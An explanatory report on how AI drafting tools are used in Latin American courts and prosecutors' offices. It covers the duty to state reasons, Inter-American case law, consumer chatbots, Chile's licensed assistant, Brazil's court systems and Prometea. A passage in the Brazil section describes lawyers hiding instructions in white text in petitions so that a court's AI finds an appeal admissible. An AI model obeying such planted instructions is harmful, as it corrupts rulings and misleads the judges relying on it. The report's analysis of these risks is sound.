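# Accountability for AI-drafted decisions in Latin American courts and prosecutors' offices

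## What a judgment must contain and who writes it

Judges, court clerks and prosecutors in Latin America use AI drafting tools, which are built on large language models, to write or rewrite parts of their rulings, opinions and filings. The practice drew public attention in early 2023, when several judges said openly that they had consulted ChatGPT, and it has since reached courts and prosecutors' offices in Chile, Argentina, Colombia, Brazil and Mexico. Some officials have signed AI drafts without reading them closely enough to notice precedents that do not exist.

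Accountability for an AI-drafted decision depends on whether an identifiable official has checked it and whether the people it affects can find out how it was produced and contest it. Most of the relevant rules predate the technology and specify what a judgment must contain and what the parties can demand of the person who signs it.

### The parts of a judgment

A judgment in the region's civil-law systems normally has three parts. Balmaceda Errázuriz (2026), in *Las resoluciones judiciales dictadas por las Cortes de Apelaciones*, a manual for Chile's Judicial Academy, describes the Chilean version, which follows article 170 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The opening part identifies the parties and summarises what each asked for. The reasoning gives the factual and legal grounds for the decision, with the statutes that apply or, where there are none, the principles of equity. The operative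 part decides the dispute. It must resolve every claim and defence that the parties raised in time, with narrow exceptions, and it may not go beyond them.

Colombian law is similar. Article 280 of the General Procedural Code, which appears in Dato Jurídico's *La motivación de las sentencias*, limits the reasoning to a critical examination of the evidence and the legal arguments strictly necessary for the conclusions, and calls for brevity and precision.

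The duty to state reasons (*motivación* in Spanish, *fundamentação* in Portuguese) is the obligation to set out the facts, evidence and law that lead to a decision. In Chile, a civil judgment with no reasons is open to annulment (*nulidad*), in which a higher court rules that the decision is void and must be made again. Balmaceda Errázuriz states that mistaken reasons are not grounds for annulment, although reasons that contradict and so cancel one another count as no reasons. A party who thinks the reasoning is wrong has to use the ordinary appeal, and an appeals court that agrees with the outcome can replace the bad paragraphs with its own and confirm the judgment. The court may well therefore remove a fluent but mistaken passage, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and leave the decision in place.

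Judges disagree about how much reasoning a judgment needs. In October 2025 Chile's Corte de Apelaciones de Santiago (2025), an appeals court, annulled an acquittal in a criminal case about insults on television and online. The trial judgment had referred to offensive expressions without recording which words the accused had used, when or where. The majority said that reasons let the parties and higher courts check that the judge's conclusions are rational, and tie the legal classification to verifiable facts. It considered merely apparent reasoning equivalent to a denial of justice. One judge dissented, writing that the recordings were in evidence, everyone at the hearing had discussed them, and the judgment was clear enough for the parties and a higher court to follow. She added that annulment should be a last resort.

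The dispute did not involve AI, but the idea of apparent reasoning is important for AI drafts. A language model easily produces paragraphs that look like legal reasoning, and the Santiago majority's test is whether such paragraphs include the particular facts of the case.

### The rights behind the duty

The common standard is Article 8 of the Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights*, a treaty that binds all five countries above. Its first paragraph gives everyone the right to have their case heard reasonably soon by a competent, independent and impartial court that the law had already set up beforehand. This right covers civil, labour and tax disputes as well as criminal charges. The second paragraph adds minimum guarantees for people accused of a crime, including detailed notice of the charges, time and means to prepare a defence, a lawyer, the chance to examine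 witnesses, and an appeal to a higher court.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reads a duty to state reasons into the phrase "due guarantees" in Article 8 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which does not state the duty expressly. The Court explained the duty most fully in *Apitz Barbera v. Venezuela* (2008), a case about judges whom Venezuela had removed from office for a legal error. It described reasons as "the exteriorization of the reasoned justification that allows a conclusion to be reached", and said that decisions that could affect human rights need them because otherwise "they would be arbitrary decisions". A reasoned judgment shows that the court weighed the arguments and analysed the evidence, "demonstrates to the parties that they have been heard", and gives them something to argue against before a higher court.

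In *Apitz*, the disciplinary body copied out the judges' arguments but assessed them only by summarising what a chamber of the Supreme Court had already concluded. The Inter-American Court found no reasoning on how serious the offence was or whether removal was proportionate. A judge who signs a machine's reasons without forming their own view looks rather like that disciplinary body. The parallel is limited, though, because borrowing reasons is lawful in some settings. A Chilean appeals court can confirm a judgment in one sentence and thereby adopt the lower court's reasoning, but that reasoning comes from a judge who heard the parties.

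The duty to give reasons "does not require a detailed response to every argument", according to the Inter-American Court, and what suffices depends on the nature of the decision. In a later Argentine case, the Court said that a judgment must set out, in rational form, "the reasons that led the judge" to decide as they did. Taken literally, this requirement is a problem for any judge who decides first and then has a tool write the justification, because the text could be rational without giving the judge's actual reasons.

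The leading case on appeals is *Herrera Ulloa v. Costa Rica* (2004). A Costa Rican court had convicted a journalist of defamation, and his only remedy was cassation, a review of legal errors in which he could not bring new evidence about whether he had committed the crime. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that this was inadequate. It wrote that a remedy may have any name, provided that it "guarantees a full review of the decision being challenged", and that it must be accessible, without formalities so complex that the right becomes illusory. Costa Rica later widened its criminal appeals, and the Court closed the case. For someone whose conviction rests on an AI draft, full review means that the higher court can re-examine the facts in the draft as well as its legal form. The Convention's text guarantees an appeal only to people accused of crimes, so civil litigants depend more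 on national law.

*Herrera Ulloa* also concerned impartiality. The justices who rejected the journalist's appeal had earlier annulled his acquittal, and the Court found that they should have stood aside. Its test had a subjective side (the judge must have no personal bias) and an objective side (no ascertainable facts may give legitimate grounds for doubt), under which even appearances can count. In *Apitz* the Court treated the right to challenge a judge as a tool for building trust in the courts. A party can use that right against a judge with a known connection to the other side, but it is hard to see how a party could raise a similar doubt about software without knowing that the judge had used it.

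*Apitz* also distinguishes appeals, which correct a decision, from disciplinary proceedings, which examine the judge's conduct. A state may not remove judges merely because a higher court overturned one of their rulings.

### Drafting by clerks

Judges relied on other people's drafts long before AI. The court clerk who prepares these drafts is called the *relator* in Chile, the *proyectista* or *secretario* in Mexico and the *assessor* in Brazil. During one period, a single central unit of clerks at Mexico's Supreme Court drafted 80% of the judgments the court approved in the constitutional cases the unit handled.

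For *Em busca de uma teoria da assessoria judiciária*, Rocha (2024) sent information requests to 25 courts in Brazil and interviewed 74 clerks at the state court of Rio de Janeiro. He disputes two common complaints, that interns actually control the decisions and that judges pick their clerks for friendship or political ties, and explores the idea of the clerk as an auxiliary in the decision. For *Os juízes criminais e seus assessores*, Sampaio and Kant de Lima (2021) interviewed staff in the offices of criminal judges in the city of Rio de Janeiro, and they put "trust" (*confiança*) near the centre of their account of how judgments get written.

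The formal rules rest on the assumption that a judge writes the judgment. In a Chilean appeals court, at least three judges vote in private, where they may call in the *relator*. The court then assigns one of its members to draft the ruling, strictly following what was voted. If the drafting has to wait, the court tells the parties which judge will do it. The other judges review the draft, all of them sign, and the judgment ends with the drafter's name. The Santiago ruling of October 2025 names its drafter in this way and records that one judge who had taken part in the vote did not sign because of absence.

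When a judge delegates drafting to a clerk, the people involved can still answer for the text. A judge who doubts a citation can ask the clerk where it came from, and the clerk can check the file, admit a mistake and face consequences for it. A language model cannot be held to account in this way. If a user asks why it cited a precedent, it generates new text, which may not reflect how it produced the citation.

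It seems fair to object that the parties never got to question the clerk either, and that judges have surely signed clerks' drafts unread. The old system's safeguard was weaker than its formalities suggest, and where it worked, it did so because at least one person had read the case. A clerk who checks an AI draft against the file preserves that safeguard, but it is lost when the clerk trusts the tool without checking its draft and the judge trusts the clerk.

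### How a language model writes

A large language model is a statistical program trained on a very large body of text. Given some text, it calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. The system picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Further training steers the output towards useful answers. The user starts the process with a prompt, a written instruction such as a request to summarise a claim or draft grounds for rejecting an appeal. Because the choice among candidates usually involves some chance, the same prompt can produce different wording a second time, and nobody can reliably reconstruct a draft by re-entering the prompt.

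*Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales* (2025), a set of guidelines from the Justice Studies Center of the Americas (CEJA) in Santiago, notes in its definition of AI that these systems emulate parts of human cognition without understanding content as a person does.

This way of writing explains the false citations. References to rulings have a regular form, with a court, a case number and a year, and a model trained on thousands of them can generate another. The correct number for a famous precedent appears so often in the training text that it is also the most probable one. For an obscure precedent, the most probable number may only look right, and the model does not check whether a ruling with that number exists. Such plausible but false content is usually called hallucination. It is awkward in legal work because lawyers tend to assume that somebody looked up a precise reference.

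Many newer tools add retrieval, in which a search program looks through a database of case law, statutes or documents from the case file and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model writes anything. The model can then draw on the actual wording of a ruling, and the tool can link each citation to its source. Invented precedents should become much rarer, but the search can still miss the ruling that controls the case, and the database can be out of date. The model can also misstate what a real judgment held or present one party's argument as the court's conclusion. These errors can be harder to catch than an invented case, because anyone can check in a minute whether a case number exists, but checking what a ruling says requires reading it.

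### Backlog and the first public uses

Heavy caseloads give courts a reason to want such tools. In Brazil the average judge issued 1,808 judgments in 2019, about seven per working day, and output per judge had grown by roughly a third over the previous decade or so. Congestion is high across the region, according to CEJA, and AI has entered the courts both formally and informally, mostly without clear rules. CEJA sees little risk and much benefit in administrative uses, but it is far more wary of tools that help with the decision itself, because they can affect how a judge becomes convinced of the facts and whether the parties can understand and contest the reasons.

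The first cases to make the news involved general-purpose chatbots that judges had chosen themselves. In Colombia, a judge in Cartagena copied four prompts and ChatGPT's answers into a ruling on a *tutela*, the country's fast constitutional action for protecting fundamental rights, and a magistrate soon used the chatbot as well. By early March 2023, five of the ten appeals judges competing for a seat on Chile's Supreme Court were discussing AI in the judiciary. Two more cases followed at the end of that month, one in Peru and one in Mexico. *Judges and Magistrates in Peru and Mexico Have ChatGPT Fever* (Gutiérrez, 2023) describes both in detail. The press in both countries welcomed them as innovation.

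The Mexican case concerned the duty to state reasons. On 29 March the Superior Chamber of the federal Electoral Tribunal was reviewing a local court's judgment on advertisements that used the phrase "you know who" (*ya sabes quién*). The question was whether voters would take the phrase as a sign of support from Mexico's president. The chamber's president, Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón, thought the local court had failed to analyse the context. He read out answers from ChatGPT on his phone, which identified the phrase with President López Obrador and traced it to the 2018 campaign. He argued that if a chatbot could explain the context, a court could be expected to do so too. His colleague José Luis Vargas replied that he would be worried if the tribunal's decisions came to be based on "what ChatGPT says".

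Rodríguez Mondragón told the hearing what he had asked the chatbot and what it answered, so everyone present could dispute it. Gutiérrez objects to the source, because chatbots mix invented material into their answers. He thinks judges should not use those answers to justify a ruling without verifying every sentence. This objection was strong against the ChatGPT of 2023, and it still applies to any factual answer whose source the judge has not seen.

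The Peruvian use was more modest and left less to examine. On 27 March a civil judge in San Juan de Miraflores, in Lima, had to divide the cost of child support between two parents on appeal. He wrote that with ChatGPT's assistance it was appropriate to apply "mathematical proportion", meaning that a parent with 60% of the joint income would pay 60% of the expenses. Anyone can check that method, but the ruling disclosed neither the prompt nor the answer. It also did not make clear whether the judge had asked the chatbot to do the sum, a task at which the models of that time often failed. The only record of the conversation was a footnote with its web address, which nobody else could open.

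## The AI tools that courts use to draft

If the Lima judge had used a system run by the judiciary, someone there could at least have looked for the conversation behind the footnote. Judges and clerks in the region now use language models in three ways. Some open a consumer chatbot on their own initiative, some use a general assistant licensed by the judiciary, and some use a system that a court has built or commissioned for its own files. The underlying model may be much the same in all three, but the choice of tool determines which documents the model receives, who keeps a copy of them, and whether anyone else knows that a machine wrote the draft.

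### Sorting cases and drafting decisions

The first well-known AI systems in the region's courts helped screen cases rather than write rulings. Victor, which Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) developed with the University of Brasília, identifies the types of document in an appeal from a lower court and indicates whether the appeal raises a question that the STF has already marked as important beyond the parties. PretorIA has a similar role at Colombia's Constitutional Court, which receives every tutela judgment in the country for possible review and can take up only a small fraction of them. Colombians file more than 600,000 tutelas a year, according to *Los jueces y la IA*, an autumn 2026 column in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder. PretorIA searches the judgments for features the Court has defined beforehand, and officials use the results when they choose cases.

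Both systems produce labels, which a court can test by having people classify a sample by hand and counting how often the system's labels match theirs. A draft has no single correct version to compare it with. Sorting can still harm someone, since the Court may never look at a tutela that PretorIA fails to flag, and the applicant would have trouble finding out why. But unlike a label, a drafted paragraph can go straight into a judgment's reasons under the judge's signature.

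Searching for case law used to be separate from drafting, because search engines return documents that other people wrote. A chatbot writes its own account of the rulings, so a clerk who uses one for research may be drafting without realizing it.

### Chatbots that judges and clerks open themselves

The user of a consumer chatbot chooses whether to enter a question, some paragraphs or a whole PDF from the case file. The chatbot writes an answer, sometimes after searching the web, and the user copies the useful parts into a word processor. The court's case-management system receives only the finished text. A clerk can give that text to a judge without mentioning the chatbot, in which case only the clerk and the chatbot company have a record of the exchange.

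In Argentina's largest published trial, officials in most cases used ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot through free accounts or subscriptions they had taken out themselves, without the judiciary as intermediary. UBA-IALAB, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the University of Buenos Aires law faculty, ran the trial with JUFEJUS, the board of the country's provincial high courts, and reported the findings in *Resultados Preliminares del Programa Piloto de Uso Estratégico y Responsable de IA*. Such use is not limited to pilots. SCBA (2026), the Supreme Court of Buenos Aires province, acknowledged in a July resolution that AI was already in use "formally and informally" and was entering the judiciary's own working routines.

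In Mexico, a federal civil court used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in 2025 to calculate the amount of a guarantee. Cuarto Poder reports that the case led to two non-binding precedents, one of which requires transparency and human supervision. Comparing answers from three chatbots would catch a slip that only one of them made, but not a wrong figure or a mistaken assumption in the question, because all three start from the same premise.

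*Cuando la IA nos gane el juicio (II)* (Galindo, 2026) reports that Arístides Guerrero, a justice of Mexico's Supreme Court, also consulted a chatbot during a plenary session in September 2025 to explain a legal concept. He did not announce it, whereas Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón had read his chatbot's answers aloud. Guerrero later acknowledged that he uses the technology and said he would continue.

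Consumer AI accounts are the worst option for confidential files. Whatever the user pastes goes to a company that has no contract with the court, on terms the user accepted when opening the account. Depending on the service and its settings, the company may store the conversation and use it to improve its models. Case files contain medical reports, bank records, children's testimony and the addresses of people who have asked a judge for protection.

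The usual safeguard is to remove personal data before uploading anything. UBA-IALAB required attention to data protection in its pilot. In its earlier tests, the need to anonymise had limited what people could do, especially when the provider would not negotiate its privacy terms. Anonymising a long file by hand takes time, which reduces the benefit of using the tool. It can also fail, because a detailed account of an accident in a small town may identify the victim even without a name.

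The judiciary of the State of Mexico, which surrounds much of Mexico City, adopted rules on AI that took effect on 11 November 2026. Staff may not enter case files, personal data that they have not anonymised, secret information or the testimony of minors into chatbots or open platforms outside the institution's infrastructure, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Vigilará Poder Judicial del Edomex a abogados que usen IA en juicios* (2026). El Financiero's *¿Puede la IA impartir justicia?* (2026) stresses that staff may still use AI for other work. Whoever uses it is responsible for the result, and staff must check any references it suggests. The rules also bar AI from weighing evidence and deciding cases. The ban on uploads addresses the right danger but is hard to enforce, because a court can block a website on its own network but cannot see what a clerk types into a phone.

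### Chile's licensed assistant

Chile's judiciary has tried to replace private chatbots with one approved product. In August 2026 the president of the Supreme Court, Gloria Ana Chevesich, sent the appeals courts a circular warning that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was the only authorised platform, because it "guarantees confidentiality and an institutional environment". The circular became widely known in October, when Cooperativa.cl's *Poder Judicial asume, con "máxima cautela", el uso de la inteligenica artificial* (2026) reported it after a controversy about AI at the Santiago appeals court. The judiciary adopted a broader policy the same month.

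Copilot Chat works much like a consumer chatbot. The judge or clerk types a request, pastes text or attaches a document, and receives a summary, a rewritten passage or a draft. Microsoft designed it as a general assistant, not specifically for Chilean procedure or court files. The user selects the material, so the assistant will not use an exhibit that the clerk forgot to attach.

When an employee signs in to Copilot with an institutional account, Microsoft agrees by contract to handle the data on the customer's behalf and not to train its general models on the prompts. The institution can also set rules for keeping the conversations and searching them later. This is an improvement over a private account, but the file still goes to an outside company's systems. The protection depends on signing in correctly, because Microsoft has a consumer product with the same name, and the arrangement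 does not cover a judge who opens the consumer version with a personal account.

Chevesich's reason concerns confidentiality, and the licence does little to improve accuracy. Copilot Chat can hallucinate like any other model, and the institutional setting may make a tired reader less suspicious of its output. Authorisation also gives clerks who use the approved tool less reason to hide it from the judge.

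UBA-IALAB points out that the boundary between private and institutional use was already blurring by the end of 2024. Software companies had begun adding generative functions to the word processors, spreadsheets and video-meeting programs that courts used every day, and some of these functions switched on automatically. The laboratory concludes that rules requiring specific authorisation or explicit notice of AI use could become obsolete. That seems right for unrequested grammar suggestions, but it is less convincing for a request to write the grounds of a judgment, which a person has to make deliberately in any program.

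### Brazil's court systems

Brazil has gone furthest in building generative tools into the courts' own software. In December 2024, the STF launched MARIA, short for "support module for drafting with artificial intelligence", with three initial functions. It uses a justice's finished vote to write the *ementa*, the structured summary at the head of a Brazilian ruling. It uses the documents in certain appeals to write the *relatório*, the part of the judgment that recounts the case and the parties' arguments. In *reclamações*, complaints that a lower court or public authority has disregarded the STF's rulings, it reads the opening petition and answers questions that the justices' offices ordinarily ask.

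A poor *ementa* can mislead later readers, but they can check it against the vote it summarises. The *relatório* is written before the vote, so if it leaves out one of the defendant's arguments, a justice who relies on it may decide the case without knowing that the argument exists. The error will then look like an omission in the reasoning rather than a machine error.

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the final authority on interpreting federal statutes, introduced Logos in February 2025. It too writes the *relatório*, and it analyses a very common type of appeal, in which a party contests a lower court's refusal to send a case up to the STJ. Logos sets out the grounds for that refusal and checks whether the appellant has answered each of them, since the STJ can reject an appeal that leaves one unanswered. This analysis is much closer to deciding a case than writing the *relatório* is.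 Logos produces it for the justice's office, but whether the appellant answered every ground may be the only question that matters in a case that ends at this stage.

Smaller courts rarely have the money to develop such systems, and the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, encourages them to share. Its Sinapses platform lets courts reuse AI models that other courts have developed. Apoia, a generative assistant that started at the federal regional court in Rio de Janeiro, is available to other courts through the national digital platform that the CNJ coordinates. It summarises files and drafts reports and *ementas*. CNJ Resolution 615 of 2025 regulates all of these tools.

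Each of these systems takes documents from the electronic file, so nobody needs to paste them into a website. A clerk or justice can edit or discard the draft, and the parties normally see only the decision that follows. Confidentiality is easier to protect because the court already holds the file and can restrict access to it. But a system built for a court may still send text to a commercial model on a supplier's cloud. The data then leaves the court, and the parties depend on a contract they have probably never seen.

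A direct connection to the case file also creates a weakness, because the parties write much of what is in it. A language model receives the clerk's instruction and the lawyer's petition as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are orders. A lawyer can therefore hide an instruction, such as one to find the appeal admissible, in white text on a white page, where the clerk won't see it but the model will process it. Cuarto Poder reports that people in Brazil have received fines for using white text to manipulate a court's AI. The person who writes a petition can thus partly control its summary, and a clerk who has read only the summary would have difficulty noticing.

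### How many judges and clerks use them

The fullest survey for Brazil predates MARIA and Logos. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024) analysed a questionnaire that the CNJ gave to judges and court staff. About half of the respondents had tried a text-generating AI, though not necessarily at work, and most of those who had used it rarely or occasionally. Most relied on open tools from the internet, some had bought their own subscription, and very few used anything that a court had provided. That last finding is now out of date, and overall use has probably risen too, since the survey already found strong interest among people who had not yet started.

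Respondents to the survey made considerable use of these tools for research, including searches for precedents, although Maranhão considers generative AI unsuitable as a search engine. Most users did not tell their colleagues or their superior, so a judge might not know that a clerk's citations needed extra checking. Maranhão links users' silence partly to uncertainty about whether the practice was lawful and ethical, and recommends that courts provide official tools and training so that people use AI openly. This is a good argument for Chile's approach. It also shows the risk of a ban, which will lead some people to stop and others to hide their use more carefully.

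The Chilean figures are much lower. In April 2026 Ricardo Lillo, a law professor at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, presented results from a survey of civil judges that he had carried out with two colleagues. His slides for the country's Judicial Academy, *Inteligencia Artificial en la Justicia*, report that 10% of the judges said they used AI in their judicial work. This seems to be an undercount, because 24% used speech-recognition software but did not identify it as AI. About 51% had never received training in information technology. The slides give neither the number of judges nor the date of the survey, so the percentages are weak evidence.

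Lillo also describes what he calls invisible AI in Chilean courts. Judges search for rulings and doctrine with ChatGPT without checking the results, and they edit decisions with Gemini or Copilot without declaring it. He does not estimate how common these practices are. He quotes a 2024 UNESCO finding that 44% of judicial operators in 96 countries had used tools such as ChatGPT for work. Differences between the surveys help explain the gap between that figure and the 10% reported in Chile. UNESCO's group included more than judges, while the Chilean survey asked civil judges about their judicial work. The Brazilian survey counted anybody who had ever tried the technology. None of the surveys can count people who would rather not say, or clerks whose judges assumed that nobody in the office used it.

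The Argentine pilot shows more clearly what people do with a chatbot once they have permission. Volunteers from courts across the country, including judges, secretaries and administrative staff, recorded their requests and the chatbot's answers in spreadsheets. UBA-IALAB collected 2,845 interactions. Drafting was the most common task (30.7%), followed by analysing information (17.3%), searching for it (11.7%) and devising arguments and legal structures (10.6%). In second-instance courts, which review other judges' work, analysis was slightly more common than drafting. When UBA-IALAB sorted the interactions by stage of the proceedings instead, drafting accounted for 43% of those at the appeal stage.

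The laboratory also grouped the prompts by subject. Some participants had asked for help analysing evidence, interpreting witness statements and writing the evidentiary grounds of judgments, tasks that the State of Mexico's rules now reserve for people. How often this happened is unclear, because UBA-IALAB divides four of its categories into three subtypes each, and every subtype makes up about a third of its category. Real requests are unlikely to be so evenly distributed, so the pattern probably comes from the sorting method.

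### Time savings and who measured them

Most of the speed figures come from the institutions that own or promote the tools. Cuarto Poder reports the courts' own numbers for Victor and PretorIA, and notes that no independent audit has examined the quality of the resulting decisions. The Argentine example comes from 29 tests that UBA-IALAB and JUFEJUS ran in seven jurisdictions, including Mendoza, before the national pilot.

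| Task | Without the tool | With the tool | Who measured | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination of an appeal at the STF (Victor) | 44 minutes | 5 seconds | The court | No independent audit |
| Review work on tutelas at Colombia's Constitutional Court (PretorIA) | One person's day | Under 2 minutes | The court | No independent audit |
| Listing the grounds of a constitutional appeal in Argentina (generative AI) | About 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Judges and officials with the university laboratory | None reported |

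The first two rows concern sorting, so they are not evidence that AI speeds up the writing of judgments. The third is closer to drafting. UBA-IALAB calls it a 90% improvement, but does not state whether the two and a half minutes include checking the list against the appeal. This matters because an official who checks properly has to read the appeal, which presumably took most of the original 25 minutes. An official who does not check gets the full time saving, but risks missing a ground that the tool left out, which the court would then fail to answer.

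Across the 29 tests, the laboratory found efficiency gains of 77% on highly complex tasks, 38% on those of medium complexity and 28% on simple ones. One explanation for this surprising order is that complex tasks involve more reading and writing, which a model does quickly. But errors are also hardest to see in complex tasks, and volunteers in the later pilot said the tools struggled with complex legal documents and highly specialised questions, and that their answers needed further correction. Some of the apparent gain on complex tasks may therefore come from leaving out checking time, either because people did not check the answers or because nobody timed the checking.

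In the national pilot, the volunteers rated each result from 1 to 5 for time and for quality. Every tool averaged higher for time than for quality, with ChatGPT at 4.30 and 3.78, Gemini at 3.97 and 3.33, and Copilot at 3.81 and 3.63. These ratings are the impressions of the people who made the drafts, and UBA-IALAB reports no second reader who compared the drafts with the case file or with a version written without AI. The laboratory, which also helped develop Prometea, a drafting system for prosecutors, set out to promote responsible use as well as evaluate it.

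The pilot used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and early versions of Gemini, which are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a repeat of the pilot would very likely produce higher scores. To find out whether judges using AI issue sound decisions faster, researchers would also have to time the checking and have independent lawyers assess the finished rulings.

### Mexico's Supreme Court opens its offices to AI

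Mexico's federal courts have strong reasons to want quick results. Galindo cites an assessment in which the body that administers them found some delay in 210,459 case files, 62.7% of those ready for decision. Law firms have adopted AI and, he argues, file more claims because of it, while the courts issue no more judgments than before. Many of the 881 judges whom voters elected in 2025 also inherited cases that someone else had begun.

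On 4 September 2026 the full Supreme Court approved the use of AI in its justices' offices. According to a column in Cuarto Poder, it did not specify the tool, the provider or any guidelines. The columnist supports an institutional assistant that finds precedents and summarises records, but wants rules first: a list of permitted and prohibited uses, secure servers, a note in the case file whenever AI is used, and access to the same tools for the defence.

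The Court does not appear to have published guidelines by early December. The algorithm it announced in October, described in *Corte moderniza distribución de expedientes para ministros con el algoritmo* (Domínguez, 2026), assigns incoming cases among the nine justices, generally at random, and is not used for drafting. The State of Mexico's November rules bind that state's judiciary, not the federal Supreme Court. Clerks in the justices' offices are allowed to use AI and still have general duties of secrecy and data protection, but they have no published instruction on whether they may put a sealed file into a private ChatGPT account.

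## AI drafting in prosecutors' offices

Prosecutors write much of the material that court clerks and their tools later summarise, and some prosecutors now use AI to draft it. This material includes criminal charges, appeals, and requests to hold a suspect in custody, search a house or close a case. In several countries, prosecutors also send courts legal opinions (*dictamen* in Spanish, *parecer* in Portuguese) on disputes between other parties, such as a family's housing claim against a city government.

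### How a prosecutor's accountability differs from a judge's

A prosecutor is a party to a criminal case and does not owe the impartiality that a judge does, and a charge decides nothing until a court has heard the other side. Errors in an AI-drafted charge matter less when the defence has a good chance of finding them. The defence can do this reasonably well at a contested trial, but much less well at a custody hearing soon after an arrest, when it may have had only an hour with the file. It can hardly do so at all in shortened procedures, where the defendant accepts the prosecutor's account in return for a lower sentence and no witness testifies.

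Many of a prosecutor's decisions never reach a judge. Chile's Code of Criminal Procedure allows prosecutors to shelve a case provisionally if they have no useful leads and no judge has yet intervened, though the victim can ask them to reopen it. If a clerk used a chatbot to summarise the complaint and the summary left out a witness, the decision to shelve the case would look the same as a careful one. No court would examine it unless the victim took the matter further.

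Prosecutors have their own duty to state reasons. In Brazil, article 43 of the national law on the prosecution service requires them to give the legal grounds for what they file. Unlike a judge, a prosecutor may argue one side. When a fact is missing from a charge, the defence sees only the finished document and cannot tell whether the prosecutor left it out for tactical reasons or the AI tool omitted it. Chilean prosecutors must also investigate facts that favour the suspect as carefully as incriminating ones. A prompt that asks only for a draft charge works against that duty, because the model will select facts that support the charge.

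### Prometea

The region's best-known drafting system for prosecutors is Prometea, which the prosecution service of the City of Buenos Aires adopted in 2017. Camacho (2025) reports that the system is proprietary, although a member of the office developed it with public funds. She wrote her paper, *Response to call for inputs for the thematic report*, for the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales and addressed it to the United Nations expert on judicial independence.

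The office used Prometea in administrative and tax litigation, where the office gives courts opinions on large numbers of similar claims. Through a chat window, Prometea prompted the user for the case number and the details that the opinion needed. It compared the lower courts' rulings in the case with earlier ones and predicted the outcome that the office would recommend. Each common outcome had a model opinion, and Prometea filled in the matching one. The prosecutor could then edit the draft and sign it. The opinion did not bind the court, so the harm from a mistake was limited as long as the judges did not simply adopt the opinion.

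Unlike ChatGPT, Prometea used machine learning to choose a text that lawyers had mostly written beforehand, so it was unlikely to invent a precedent. Its typical mistake would be to choose the wrong model opinion, for instance by treating a claim with an unusual feature as routine. The draft would then be well written and cite real cases, but it would not fit the claim.

Camacho reports the developers' claims that Prometea automated at least 57% of the repetitive tasks in preparing decisions and cut work that typically took 90 minutes to about one minute. Camacho points out that these efficiency figures were not independently audited. One minute is too short for a person to read the file, and repetitive tasks are only part of a lawyer's work. Prometea's promoters also publicised a 96% success rate for its predictions. This presumably measures how often the system picked the outcome the office's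 own lawyers would have picked. If the office tended to oppose some kinds of claim too readily, a system that copied this habit would score well.

Camacho objects mainly to the task Prometea was given. She separates auxiliary uses of AI, such as sorting files, from substitutive uses, in which the system takes over core work like drafting the reasons for a decision, and she classes Prometea as substitutive. She also warns that officials may delegate more and more over time. A defender of Prometea could reply that lawyers in such offices had always worked from templates, which is persuasive for claims that really are identical. But deciding whether a claim is identical takes legal judgment, and Prometea was predicting the result of that judgment.

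The developers offered the system abroad without an independent evaluation. Colombia's Constitutional Court piloted it before adopting PretorIA in 2020. Camacho describes the court's early launch of AI as over-enthusiastic and confusing to the public and to people in the justice system. In Paraguay, civil-society groups objected in 2019 to negotiations with the Supreme Court, and the results of a reported pilot there are unknown.

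According to Camacho, the Buenos Aires prosecution service moved from Prometea to ChatGPT in 2024 for drafting and predicting outcomes in labour cases about pay. The headline of the press article she cites refers to courts, so it is unclear which institution switched. Supporters of the change said that "legal professionals are no longer the protagonists, but merely editors". Editing is harder than it was with Prometea, because editors can no longer rely on a template's citations.

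### Crime analysis and risk scoring

Prosecutors also use AI for tasks other than drafting, such as crime analysis, which looks for patterns across cases, and risk scoring, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a hearing. In 2017 Colombia's national prosecution service licensed Fiscal Watson, an IBM system that looks for crime patterns during investigations. Camacho cites research showing that IBM keeps a copy of the service's case database. It is unclear what will happen to the copy when the contract ends. The public cannot see the system's technical specifications, for reasons of national security or IBM's intellectual property.

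Prosecutors in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais are interested in AI for a different purpose, gathering evidence for civil suits. An issue of their journal MPMG Jurídico, *O desafio da prova e a inteligência artificial na tutela coletiva* (2026), describes software that detects illegal deforestation by comparing satellite images.

Tools that find patterns or calculate scores produce evidence, or a reason to look for it, and an opposing expert can test the result if the court gives access to the data. A charge drafted with a language model is the prosecutor's own statement, and nobody calls an expert to test its wording. If a prosecutor pastes a pattern or score into the prompt, the model may turn a possible link between two crimes into an assertion that the same person committed both. The defence would need to see the original pattern or score to notice the change.

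### Brazil's prosecutors and their missing national rule

Só Notícias' *Ministério Público de MT debate uso de IA em julgamentos* (2026) reports two prosecutors' personal impressions of using AI, shared at a meeting on AI in jury trials that the prosecution service of Mato Grosso, Brazil, held on 9 October 2026. One demonstrated platforms that analyse case files, organise evidence, draft documents and help build an argument, and said that he always reviews the text, however reliable the AI may be. The other said that AI had considerably shortened his preparation and improved his trials.

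Mistakes are harder to trace in jury trials. Brazilian juries try murders and other intentional crimes against life, and the jurors vote in secret without giving reasons. If a prosecutor repeats an AI summary that misstates a witness's testimony, the verdict will not reveal the error, so the defence has to catch it in the courtroom.

The National Council of the Public Prosecutor's Office (CNMP), which oversees prosecutors much as the CNJ oversees courts, has discussed generative AI since early 2023. A lawyer asked the council to act after testing the free version of ChatGPT and finding some of its suggestions imprecise. The council member in charge closed the file on 7 February and reopened it in April (CNMP, *Pedido de Providências n° 1.00085/2023-10*, 2023). He had first reasoned that nothing pointed to harm and that limits on the tools would achieve little, since prosecutors must assess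 any suggestion before relying on it. But harm was unlikely to be discovered while no national rule required prosecutors to record or mention their use of AI.

Later in 2023, two council members proposed a recommendation to all Brazilian prosecution services. CNMP explained in the draft that strict rules could deter developers and leave prosecutors behind other institutions, so the text should, for now, enable more than it restricts. The draft advises offices to avoid sharing data with tools that may train on it, prefer systems that isolate the institution's data, assess their suppliers and train their staff. The recommendation would not bind prosecutors.

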